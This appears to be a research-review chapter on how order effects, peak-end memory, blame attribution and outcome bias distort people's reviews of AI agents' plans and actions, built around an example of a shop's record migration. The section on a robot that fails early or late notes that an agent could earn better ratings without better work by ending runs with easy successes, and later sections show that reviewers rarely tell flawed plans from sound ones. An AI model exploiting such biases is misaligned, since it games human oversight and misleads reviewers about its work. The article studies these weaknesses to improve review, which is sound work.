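This version of the model applies when people ask whether each item speaks for or against a claim. When people estimate an amount, such as a quality score, they instead compare each item with their current estimate and move towards it, according to the model. Order can then matter even if every item is good. Suppose a reviewer scores a run from 0 to 1, starts at 0.5, and sees one step worth 0.9 and another worth 0.6. With full sensitivity, the model predicts a final score of about 0.71 if the better step comes last and 0.63 if the weaker one does.

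People may also expect a favourable item to reach a certain strength. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant of the model in which a favourable item lowers the belief if it falls short of a "minimum acceptable strength". For instance, a shop owner who expected the agent to compare the old and new records in full might lose confidence on learning that it will only count them, although counting them is a useful check.

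### Giving one verdict at the end

In Hogarth and Einhorn's account, a person who gives a single verdict may combine all the items first and then adjust their starting belief, called the anchor, only once, rather than after every item. If the reviewer above averages the good item and the bad one, the average is zero and the belief stays at 0.5 in either order.

A reviewer with no initial opinion needs an anchor and may take it from the first item. This produces primacy when several other items follow. Suppose there are two good items of strength +0.5 and two bad ones of strength −0.5. A good first item sets the anchor at 0.75 and a bad one sets it at 0.25. The reviewer then adjusts the anchor once, using the average of the other three items.

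| How the reviewer judges | Good, good, bad, bad | Bad, bad, good, good |
|---|---|---|
| Revises after every item | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Judges once, starting from 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judges once, with the first item as anchor | 0.63 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the first item keeps its full weight while the other three partly cancel out, so the order that starts well is judged better. In the top row, the order that ends well is judged better. The same four facts can therefore count for or against a plan, depending on how the reviewer goes through them.

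Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to switch between these ways of judging as the task changed. For mixed evidence, they predicted the following.

| Series of items | Verdict after each item | One verdict at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Towards primacy | Towards primacy |

A short series had up to about a dozen items and a long one 17 or more. The middle row differs from the first because combining complicated items all at once takes a lot of memory and attention. People who find this too hard may revise their belief after each item, even when they are asked for a judgement only at the end. In a long series, they may become less sensitive to each new item as their belief rests on more evidence.

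### How the predictions have fared

The prediction that has held up best is recency, meaning that people who give a verdict after each item of mixed evidence put more weight on the latest item. Bergus and colleagues asked 315 physicians to estimate the chance that a patient had an infection, first at the start and then after each of two kinds of information. The physicians started at 0.67. Those who saw the patient's history and examination first went up to 0.78, then down to 0.51 after the laboratory results. Those who saw the laboratory results first went down to 0.44, then up to 0.59. Both groups ended with the same information, but the final estimate was 0.08 higher in the group that saw the laboratory results first.

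The model comes close to these figures. The first revisions imply strengths of about +0.33 for the history and −0.34 for the laboratory results. With these strengths, the formula gives final estimates of 0.51 and 0.63, compared with the actual 0.51 and 0.59. The model predicts the direction of the order effect correctly but somewhat overstates its size.

Trueblood and Busemeyer tested more combinations with 291 students, who read short criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt before any evidence, after one side's evidence, and after both sides' evidence. The last column below shows the same calculation for their average ratings, with each side's strength again taken from how much its evidence changed the rating when it came first.

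| Prosecution case | Defence case | Guilt, defence last | Guilt, prosecution last | Recency effect | Effect the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Recency effects appeared in all four combinations, and the largest came where both sides were strong, as the model predicts. But the effects varied much less than its formula implies, so the model is better at predicting the direction of an order effect than its size.

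*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) directly tests the predictions about conflict. Recency appeared with inconsistent evidence and was larger when the items were further apart in value. Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, found strong short-term recency in children aged six and nine who updated their beliefs after each item, although they also formed more stable beliefs based on the whole series. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors, whose work involves gathering evidence piece by piece.

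Studies disagree about whether practice removes the recency effect. In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) had 140 students play a naval officer who must decide whether an aircraft is friendly. The students learned whether it was on a commercial air route and whether it had answered a warning, and after each fact they rated the chance that it was friendly from 0 to 100. Before practice, when the two facts conflicted, the average rating was 41.9 if the reassuring fact came first and 50.8 if it came last. The students then did 108 practice trials and could find out after each one what the aircraft really was. After this practice, the recency effect had gone. The researchers attribute this to students becoming more confident in what they had learned, so that they stopped overreacting to each new fact.

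A decade later, *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reported the opposite result from three experiments with a very similar aircraft task. Training also failed to remove recency in the 1993 study of consistent and inconsistent evidence, though that training was meant to help people understand the task. Practice therefore does not reliably prevent order effects. The students in the successful study could also check every judgement against the truth, whereas people who approve an agent's actions often never learn which approvals were mistakes.

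The model's predictions for a single verdict have been less accurate. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared the two ways of judging within one criminal case, based loosely on that of Sally Clark, a British mother whose murder convictions an appeal court overturned in 2003. Each of 159 participants read four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, one side's items before the other's. Some gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after every item, and the rest after each set of four.

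People who judged after every item gave an average final probability of guilt of 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last, and their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Among those who judged after each set, the order made no reliable difference to the probability or the verdict. A criminal case with eight pieces of evidence is a complex task, so Hogarth and Einhorn would have expected a recency effect in both groups.

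Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see a set of evidence together may build a story that explains all of it, an idea they take from earlier research on jurors. A story depends on whether its events fit together, so the order in which the two sides speak should have little influence. However, other researchers have found recency in single final verdicts, and the group that judged by sets also gave a verdict halfway through, so its last verdict was not a pure final one.

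A second experiment supports the idea that the recency effect comes from judging the last items one by one, and not just from their position at the end. The 93 participants judged the first side's evidence item by item, then read the other side's evidence all at once before giving a final rating. The final rating averaged 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups had 45 and 48 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small recency effect.

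The participants also estimated how likely each item would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Qiao and Lagnado applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to these estimates. The ratings of people who judged item by item were close to what the rule gave at each stage. Bayes' rule gives the same final answer in any order as long as each item keeps the same strength, so the order effect probably arose because evidence seemed stronger to people who had just read the other side. If so, a reviewer could reason consistently from step to step and still reach a verdict that depends on the order.

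### Peaks, endings and how long things last

People judging a past experience have a further problem, because they must rely on memory. According to the peak-end rule, they judge it mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. They also tend to neglect its duration.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) showed both effects in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. They had 32 people put a hand into painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the hand stayed in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the hand then stayed in for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When the participants had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more.

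A simple version of the rule averages the pain at the worst moment and at the last one. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 throughout the short trial, and falls from 8 to 5 during the extra half minute of the long one. The short trial then scores 8 and the long one 6.5. Adding up the pain second by second would instead rank the long trial as more painful.

Later studies mostly agree with this but leave room for other explanations. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between an experience's peak-end score and people's later rating of it. How long the experience lasted had almost no effect. The peak and end together predicted ratings better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend, but not clearly better than the average of all the moments. These two predictions will be hard to tell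 apart in many studies, because peaks and endings are part of the average and an experience with a terrible peak and end is usually bad overall. Cases where they disagree, such as the cold water, are more informative.

Duration neglect may also help explain Müller's train study, in which the rating of a whole sequence stopped falling once the AI had missed somebody in three images. The participants were judging the AI's performance, not their own discomfort, so the resemblance to duration neglect may be accidental. If reviewers of AI agents behave the same way, a fault that lasted forty steps would seem only slightly worse to them than one that lasted four.

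### A robot that fails early or late

In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of a robot's successes and failures changes how people judge it. They filmed a robot arm in six separate tasks, delivering parts for somebody to assemble a small table. The robot succeeded at two, delivered only some of the parts in two, and failed at two by delivering nothing. Each participant watched all six videos in one of three orders: failures first and successes last, failures in the middle, or a good start with failures last.

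After each video, participants rated how competently the robot had done that task, from 1 to 7. After all six, they played a short memory game meant to separate the viewing from the final questions. Then they rated the robot's competence again and answered longer sets of questions about competence and trust. The researchers analysed the answers of 53 people.

| When the robot failed | Average of the six video ratings | Rating of competence at the end | Competence, longer set | Trust, longer set |
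|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.46 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 3.68 |
| In the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 3.65 |
| At the end | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

The ratings of single videos averaged about the same in all three groups, as expected, because the groups saw the same videos. At the end, people who had just seen the failures rated the robot more than a point lower than the others did. Failures at the start lowered the robot's rating no more than failures in the middle, so there was no sign of a primacy effect.

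Only a bad ending moved a robot's final rating away from the average of its video ratings. When a robot ended on two successes, its final rating was almost equal to that average (3.44 against 3.46). The belief-adjustment model can produce this pattern if people are more sensitive to bad evidence than to good, but a separate tendency to remember recent failures would have the same result.

A robot that starts well and ends badly may be breaking down, so someone asked whether they can rely on it has reason to give its latest attempts more weight. That reasoning fits this study less well, because participants were also less willing to call the robot competent at the tasks it had already done. The six tasks were also different jobs with different parts, so their order gave little evidence of a decline. Luebbers and colleagues treat the average of the video ratings as the more accurate measure,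 and suggest that researchers collect ratings along the way and average them.

That advice concerns how to combine ratings. Luebbers and colleagues' participants rated every video one at a time, but their final ratings still showed a recency effect. In Ariely and Zauberman's experiments, rating an experience as it went along weakened the influence of its overall pattern. Their participants gave final ratings soon after the experience ended, while Luebbers and colleagues put a game between the videos and the final questions. The delay may have left people with little more than the ending to base their ratings on, though nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

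Other results on performance are mixed. Luebbers and colleagues cite a study by Smith and colleagues in which people watched a video of an ultimate frisbee player. Early skills weighed more when people rated the player at the end of the video, but not when they rated each skill as they saw it. This fits Hogarth and Einhorn's account, which expected primacy when people judge short, simple material once at the end. Luebbers and colleagues also cite a study of imaginary hotel stays, in which bad events weighed more when they came late and good events weighed more when they came early.

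A system could exploit these effects. Luebbers and colleagues propose that a robot's planner could keep tasks that are likely to fail away from the beginning and end of an interaction, or have the robot keep working for a while after a failure so that people do not remember the failure as the ending. For people who trust a robot too much, they suggest putting likely failures where they will be noticed. An AI agent could likewise earn better ratings without doing better work by finishing every run with a few easy successes.

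### Reading a plan and approving one action at a time

Judging after each item in these experiments resembles approving an agent's actions one at a time, and judging once at the end resembles reviewing a whole plan. If the analogy holds, recency should be stronger in step-by-step approval than in whole-plan review. Over a long run of approvals, though, recency should eventually weaken, because a reviewer who has already accepted dozens of harmless actions will change their mind less with each new one. That would be a mistake, since the later steps of a long plan are not reliably safer than the earlier ones.

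The analogy is limited because the items in the experiments were evidence about something that had already happened, such as a crime, and their order carried no information. But the steps of a plan act on the world, so their order can be part of what the reviewer has to judge. A reviewer who treats each step as a separate piece of evidence could easily overlook the order.

Suppose the shop's owner starts with a confidence of 0.5 in the plan and finds all five steps mildly reassuring, with a strength of +0.2 each. The belief-adjustment model predicts a final confidence of about 0.84 whether the agent deletes the old records before or after checking the copy. The model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way, so the owner would be equally confident in the dangerous order and the safe one.

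Suppose the owner dislikes the deletion itself, with a strength of −0.5, without connecting it to the check. The agent deletes the old records third, and the two agreeable steps that follow lift the owner's belief back to 0.58. In a safer order, the agent would copy the records, switch the website, check the copy, email the owner and delete the old records last. The owner's belief would then end lower, at 0.40, because the disliked step is the most recent. The exact numbers depend on the strengths chosen, but the pattern changes little with them. A harmless step late in a plan can restore a reviewer's confidence without repairing any of the damage from an earlier step.

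A reviewer can reread a written plan, unlike most of the material in these experiments. This should weaken any effect that comes from forgetting the earlier steps. The peak-end rule, for instance, is about looking back on experiences that are over, so it should matter less for a list of five steps on a screen than for an hour spent watching an agent work. Rereading is less likely to remove recency that comes from how people weigh each item. Wang, Zhang and Johnson point out that when researchers compared people's beliefs with what they remembered of the evidence, the two were largely independent. A person who remembers every step but revises their opinion after each one can still end up in the top row of the earlier table. Presenting a short plan all at once, as in Qiao and Lagnado's second experiment, may therefore help more than letting people scroll back through a series of approvals.

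The advantage of being able to reread mostly disappears for a long run, because people are unlikely to reread several hundred actions before giving an opinion. A person watching the actions as they happen is in much the same position as the people who watched the robot. If the run fails, a reviewer looking for the cause may again focus on the latest events, though blame is a different judgement from an overall rating.

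Asking for a verdict partway through can also change the final one. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people saw two opposing items, such as a negative advertisement and then a positive one, and rated the second. People who had also rated the first gave the second a more extreme rating, although they had seen the same material. Wojciechowski and colleagues then found that an early guilt rating could shift the final one in criminal cases. Their participants included judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. An approval prompt also requires a verdict partway through, so it might influence how a user feels about the finished run. The effect could be smaller, however, because a yes-or-no approval takes less thought than a rating.

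Bessis and colleagues gave the same six simplified Polish criminal cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, both of which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. The models read the incriminating part before or after the exonerating part and rated guilt from 1 to 10. In half the trials they also gave a rating after the first part. The order of the evidence had a robust effect on GPT-4o's ratings and a weaker one on GPT-5.2's. Giving an early rating also changed the final one, though in GPT-4o the change did not follow the human pattern. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or written justification did not reliably remove either effect. Replacing a human reviewer with an AI model therefore does not guarantee that order stops mattering.

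An experiment on people who review AI plans would have to separate the order in which the agent carries out the steps from the order in which the reviewer reads them. One group could read the shop's five steps in the order they would run, and another could read them in a different order, with each step numbered to show when it would run. Both groups would judge the same plan, so any difference between their verdicts would come from the reading order. A third group could read the safe version of the plan, with the check before the deletion. If reviewers are doing their job, their verdicts should change a lot when the check comes before the deletion, and little when only the reading order changes.

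## Tracing a bad result back to the step that caused it

A reviewer who sees only a bad final result has to work backwards from it. Suppose the shop's agent has finished the move and dozens of customers report that their accounts have vanished. The old records are gone and the new ones have gaps. The owner knows that the agent copied the records, switched the website, deleted the old records, checked the copy and sent an email, and wants to know which step caused the problem.

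One way to find out is to change one thing at a time and ask whether the shop would still have its records.

| Change to the run | Would the shop still have its records? |
|---|---|
| The copy comes out complete | Yes |
| The agent checks the copy before deleting | Yes, if the check finds the fault (nine times in ten) |
| The agent checks more thoroughly, but still after deleting | No |
| The agent leaves the website alone | No |
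| The agent sends no email | No |

Suppose an agent copies some records, deletes the originals, and only then checks the copy, which turns out to be faulty. The loss has at least two causes, because either a sound copy or a later deletion would have saved the records. The fault occurred in the copying, but the agent's mistake was deleting the originals before the check. A copying tool with half as many faults would halve the losses, while moving the deletion after the check would cut them by nine tenths. An owner who blamed the check because it revealed the problem might tell the agent to check twice, which wouldn't save any records because the originals would already be gone.

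When a single reward or penalty follows a long series of actions, it doesn't show which action caused it. Researchers who train AI systems by trial and error call this the credit assignment problem. Most experiments on how people handle it asked participants to divide blame between people, or between a person and an AI, so the findings apply only by analogy to the steps of one agent's plan.

### Blaming whoever went last

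Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera (2024), in *The Recency Bias in the Attribution of Credit and Blame*, tested whether someone's place in a sequence affects the blame they get. They filmed students who each assembled a whole Lego set alone, then cut the films together so that each video showed three builders working in turn. The first and last builders each placed 40% of the pieces, and the middle one 20%. Each online reviewer watched one video, learned whether the team had beaten a time limit, said who was most responsible for the result, and chose one builder to hire. Reviewers earned a $2 bonus if the builder they chose had finished the whole set in time when working alone.

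The managers knew that the researchers had formed the teams afterwards, so no last builder could have noticed that the team was running late. The editing also hid how fast each person actually worked. About 390 managers took part in the main version. The figures for the middle builder are what remains after subtracting those for the other two.

| | First builder | Middle builder | Last builder |
|---|---|---|---|
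| Hired after success | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| Hired after failure | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| Credited with the success | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| Blamed for the failure | 15% | 18% | 67% |

After a success, the differences between the first and last builders were small and could easily be due to chance. After a failure, managers hired the first builder more than three times as often as the last. As with the robot arm, a bad ending lowered people's judgments far more than a good ending raised them.

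The researchers ruled out several explanations for the hiring gap. Managers thought that the first and last builders had placed about the same number of pieces, so they had not overlooked anyone's work. Carelessness did not explain the gap either, because it was larger among managers who estimated the pieces more accurately (40 points versus 26). After a failure, more managers thought the last part was the hardest, but the gap was still 35 points after accounting for this. The gap also persisted when managers lost money if their team failed (44 points), and when the builder they hired might receive a reward (18 points).

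Managers might still have felt that the last builder should have rescued the team, but only seven participants across both studies gave this reason for their choice. In the second study, real teams worked in sequence and the builders could know how much time had passed. The last builder again fared much worse than the first after a failure, by 41 points, but this time also fared worse after a success, by 26 points. When Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera allowed for how fast each person built, the estimated gap after success was still about 21 points, with a larger margin of error, although they report that it disappeared. The finding that people treat first and last builders alike after a success therefore rests mainly on the first study.

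In the Lego task, a slow first builder did not make the next builder's work harder, whereas a faulty copy of the shop's records ruins everything that depends on it. The researchers leave open how people assign blame when steps depend on each other. If the owner judged steps as these managers judged builders, she would blame the check or the email, though neither could have saved the records.

### Changing the wrong decision

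Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied people who had to learn from results while working with two AI advisers. They analysed 26 people playing six rounds of a naval battle game. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their carrier and attacking the enemy's, making a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes. One AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and the other recommended how many to use for attack. Players could see a running score, but they learned the final result only after making all their decisions.

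The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored better when they sent them later and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered much less, so a player who had followed both advisers and lost should mainly have changed the defence.

Many players changed the attack instead. Among those who kept the same defence from one round to the next, early attackers often switched to attacking late after a bad result but usually kept their timing after a good one. Heavy defeats also pushed players towards more cautious strategies, although the riskier defence was better. With a looser definition of good and bad results, this shift towards caution was no longer reliable.

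Parakh and Feigh conclude that players tended to blame a loss on one of the AI advisers, and often on the wrong one. They also cite a study by Brailsford and colleagues, in which people tended to share responsibility for good results but to blame a single party for bad ones. Two thirds of the Lego managers likewise blamed the same builder for a failure, while credit for a success was more evenly spread. Computer simulations in *Praise many blame fewer* suggest that this approach often works for a group when leaders know little about individual skill, though the benefit depends on whether people try to improve after being blamed. A step in a plan can't improve in response to blame, so blaming one step is useful only if that step caused the bad result.

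The evidence about blame in the game is indirect because the researchers inferred blame from what players changed next. They asked players for explanations but did not analyse the answers. Players used the same five aircraft for attack and defence, so someone who delayed the attack may have wanted to keep aircraft back to defend. The "better" defence was the one that scored best in the games played, and the researchers had no proof that it was the best possible. The study is therefore stronger evidence that players corrected something that mattered little than that they held a mistaken belief about an adviser.

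### What would have happened otherwise

The table of changes to the shop's run uses counterfactuals, which are comparisons with what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) presents a model of blame based on such comparisons. In its simulated commutes, a person and an AI share a car that must cross a grid of streets in time. The person knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where traffic is heavy, and neither knows about accidents. At one point the AI asks who should drive the rest of the way, and the person decides.

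For trips that fail, the model predicts how responsible people will hold the human:

responsibility = a₁ + a₂E + a₃C + a₄(E × C)

E is how strongly one would have expected the human to make the other choice, given what they knew. C is the chance that the other choice would have got them there on time. The researchers estimated the weights a₁ to a₄ from people's answers.

Suppose the human believed that letting the AI drive had a 70% chance of success and driving themselves had a 40% chance, but chose to drive. In the model, E is then about 92%, so the choice was surprising. If the AI would have hit a traffic jam, C is low, and the human's bad choice made little difference to the outcome.

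The AI's responsibility depends on how likely the trip would have been to succeed without its driving, and on how much responsibility remains after the human's share.

Fifty participants watched 16 failed trips and rated each driver's responsibility from 0 to 100. The trips came in pairs that looked the same except for the traffic on the road not taken, which determined whether the human's other choice would have worked. People rated the human about 6.5 points more responsible when the other choice would have worked, but the plausible range for this difference ran from slightly below zero to about 14.

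| Prediction based on | Correlation with ratings of the human | Correlation with ratings of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| How long each one drove | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| The counterfactual model | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The model predicted the average ratings of the human well. For the AI, driving time alone was a better predictor, although ratings of the AI varied little between trips. The averages also hide differences between people. When Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for the best account of each person's ratings of the human, the full model fit best for only 3 of the 50 people, while time at the wheel fit best for 21. *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility* reports four experiments with 717 people that also support a mixture, in which judgements depend both on how much effort people made and on how much they could have made.

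Reviewers who judge an agent's steps by how much work each involved may miss the step that caused a bad result. Copying thousands of records could take the agent hours, while deleting them takes a moment. A reviewer who asks what else the agent could have done at each point is more likely to notice the deletion.

### Whether people blame the nearest cause

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews earlier research, which generally found that people see events close to a bad result as more responsible for it than distant ones. But this effect almost disappears when the earlier person broke a rule and the later one did not.

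In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) had players contribute to a team challenge one after another, and found that the last player got less blame or credit if the team's result was already settled. This fits the idea that people judge an action's responsibility for a result by how much it changed the chance of that result.

In the shop, that idea gives different answers depending on whether the owner treats the agent's plan as fixed. If he does, a faulty copy raises the chance of losing records from 5% to 100%, and the deletion adds nothing because it was going to happen anyway. If he thinks the agent could still have checked first, the deletion raises the chance from 10% to 100%. A reviewer who treats the plan as fixed will therefore miss what was wrong with it.

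Carro and Lagnado studied closeness to the harm in a causal chain that included an AI. Participants read about a user and an AI system whose actions ended with the AI hacking bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the harm and how much blame each deserved. The AI was always closest to the harm, but its freedom to choose what to do varied.

| Who chose what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
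|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When the user had ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user more, even though the AI carried it out. Who chose the action closest to the harm mattered more than the action itself. But giving the AI freedom over the goal as well as the method made no significant difference.

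In other versions, participants saw the developer as a strong cause even though it was distant from the harm, and this made them see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. When the researchers split the AI into a language model and the part that takes actions, participants saw the acting part as more of a cause. Someone reviewing an agent could similarly blame the command that deleted the records instead of the plan that included it, though these experiments didn't ask participants to choose between a plan and an action.

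### Judging a decision by its result

Even when it is clear who decided what, a bad result can make a reasonable decision look bad. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. Students rated that decision twice, with several other cases in between: once when the operation succeeded and once when it killed him.

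| Experiment | What people judged | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 people) | Doctor's decision to operate, from −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 2 (41 people) | The same decision, from −30 to 30 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| 3 (40 people) | Choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200, from −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| 4 (25 people) | Doctors' future competence, from 0 to 100, average of six cases | 70.5 | 67.1 |
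| 5 (111 people) | Became less willing to let another student choose for them | 1 of 56 | 20 of 55 |

The later experiments removed possible justifications for judging a decision by its result. In the third, a fair roulette wheel settled the gambles, so the person choosing could not have had extra information about the outcome. In the fourth, the doctors who made the decisions did not carry out the operations, so a death was not evidence about their surgical skill.

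In the fifth experiment, some people even preferred the worse decision. Another student chose a deck of cards, and a red card won $20 for both the student and the participant. In some versions, the student first tried a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to one that was half red. Switching was wise after a black card and unwise after a red one. For example, if every mix was equally likely at the start, a red card would raise the chance of another red to two thirds, and a black card would lower it to one third. But when the student won, 13 people became more willing to let the student decide for them and 1 became less willing. When the student lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

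After the first experiment, seven of the eight people asked said that results should not count, but those seven had still given higher ratings after good results. This may be partly because a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, though Baron and Hershey found signs of this only for some decisions. Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened think it was more likely all along. The experimenters stated the probabilities to keep the two biases apart, but both can affect a real review.

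In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, a larger difference than in the original. The bias also appeared among the 44 people who said results should not count (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought results should count, so their ratings reflected a different view of what makes a decision good rather than a mistake. Neither study included people who learned no result, so we can't tell how much success raises a rating and how much failure lowers it.

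If reviewers of AI agents share this bias, they will be too lenient towards the shop's agent whenever the copy happens to be good. They will see five finished steps and a working website, and rate the early deletion higher than they would have after a loss.

### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result makes it more likely that the decision was bad if the reviewer doesn't know everything the decision maker knew or did. Results also help people learn how risky an action is when similar decisions will come up again, as with the unknown deck. Baron and Hershey count it as bias when a result changes a reviewer's verdict on a decision even though the reviewer already has all the relevant information.

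Suppose the owner can't see the order of the agent's steps and thinks it equally likely that the agent deleted before or after the check. Deleting before the check is ten times as likely to lose the records, so if they are lost, the chance that the agent deleted first rises from 50% to 91% (10 in 11). If the move succeeds, the chance only falls to 49%. Once the owner sees the order in the trace, the result should not change their verdict on that choice.

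Researchers have disagreed about whether judging by results is a bias. Hershey and Baron argued that research had not established that it is. In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) replies that their criticism rests on a logical fallacy, and that the habit is worth studying whether or not it is a mistake. For a reviewer, whether it is a mistake depends on the information available. A reviewer can reasonably treat the shop's loss as strong evidence of a bad order before reading the trace, but never as proof, since the safer order can lose records too.

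Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision that turned out badly from the decision maker's point of view when they made it. The owner could do this by reading the trace only up to the deletion and asking whether the agent had good reason to delete the records then. The same check is useful after good results. If half of 1,000 moves use the dangerous order and about 25 of those 500 lose records, an owner who investigates only the losses will miss the other 475 moves that used the same order.

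## Reviewing an AI plan before it runs and approving actions as it runs

A reviewer who reads the shop's plan before the agent starts cannot be swayed by how the move turns out, but has only the text of the plan to go on. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an AI agent's plan at that stage, and whether the work goes better when people can edit the plan or approve each action.

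### Six tasks and four groups

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. It wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried the plan out in a simulation. Each main step of a plan became one action, such as a call to a booking service. The researchers recruited people online and analysed the answers of 248. Each person was in one of four groups and did all six tasks in random order.

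| | Agent carries out the plan alone | Person approves or corrects each action |
|---|---|---|
| Person cannot change the plan | 63 people (hands-off group) | 64 people |
| Person can edit the plan | 61 people | 60 people |

In a small pilot, people had rated how risky it felt to leave each task to the agent. Three of the six tasks came from the riskier half: making two currency trades, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair. The other three were changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's plans were flawed for all three riskier tasks and sound for the other three, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of the flaws.

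Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that the plan could produce a correct outcome. The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5, using the edited version if someone had changed it, and counted only a 5 as sound. They scored a person's trust as calibrated if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

### Most people trusted every plan

The share of people with calibrated trust ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three sound ones, depending on the task and the group. Most people may have trusted whatever the agent showed them, which would explain these results more simply than the idea that people judge worse when more is at stake.

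Suppose 87 of 100 people trust any plan that looks well organised, and the other 13 distrust every plan. If a sound plan and a flawed plan both look well organised, 87 people judge the sound one correctly, a score of 0.87, and 13 judge the flawed one correctly, a score of 0.13. The scores differ widely even though nobody distinguished the sound plan from the flawed one.

The real figures are very close to this. On average, the hands-off group distrusted the flawed plans 14% of the time and the sound plans 13% of the time. For people who approved actions but could not edit, the figures were 11% and 13%. If distrust counts as a rejection, discrimination was about one point in the first group and minus one in the second, so neither group told flawed plans from sound ones. Over all six tasks, every group's average score was 0.50 or 0.51, which is what someone would get by trusting all six plans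 or, on average, by tossing a coin.

He and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.06 between the quality of a plan and people's trust in it. Trust hardly changed with plan quality, so whether it was right depended almost entirely on the plan. The correlation of 0.72 they report between plan quality and calibrated trust is therefore not evidence that good plans helped people to judge.

The hands-off group also shows how trust compared with results, since its members changed nothing.

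| Task | Grade of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Success varied from 0% to 98%, while trust stayed between 79% and 94%. The table also shows a weakness in the scoring. The credit card plan was flawed because it had no step for looking up the full card number, yet the agent reached a correct result in 78% of runs. Participants who trusted that the plan could work were mostly right, but the researchers' measure counted them as wrong. The trip plan has the reverse problem, because the plan was sound but the agent carried it out badly. The currency plan is therefore the clearest case of misplaced trust, since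 it never worked and almost nine in ten people trusted it.

### Why a flawed plan looks trustworthy

He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were plausible. All six had a clear numbered structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The researchers also cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which people relied too much on a language model's convincing but wrong explanations.

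The same explanation would fit the shop's plan. A reader who checks only whether each line makes sense will approve both that plan and the currency plan, but the faults in Müller's train study were visible in the pictures.

The evidence for plausibility as the cause is indirect. All six plans were tidy, so there were no untidy versions of the same plans to compare them with. Participants also had little reason to think hard about the trust question, because they earned a bonus of five pence for each sound plan and each correct result but nothing for judging accurately whether to trust. They could find the fault in the currency plan only if they remembered a rule from the tutorial about how the agent turned steps into actions.

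### What editing repaired and what it damaged

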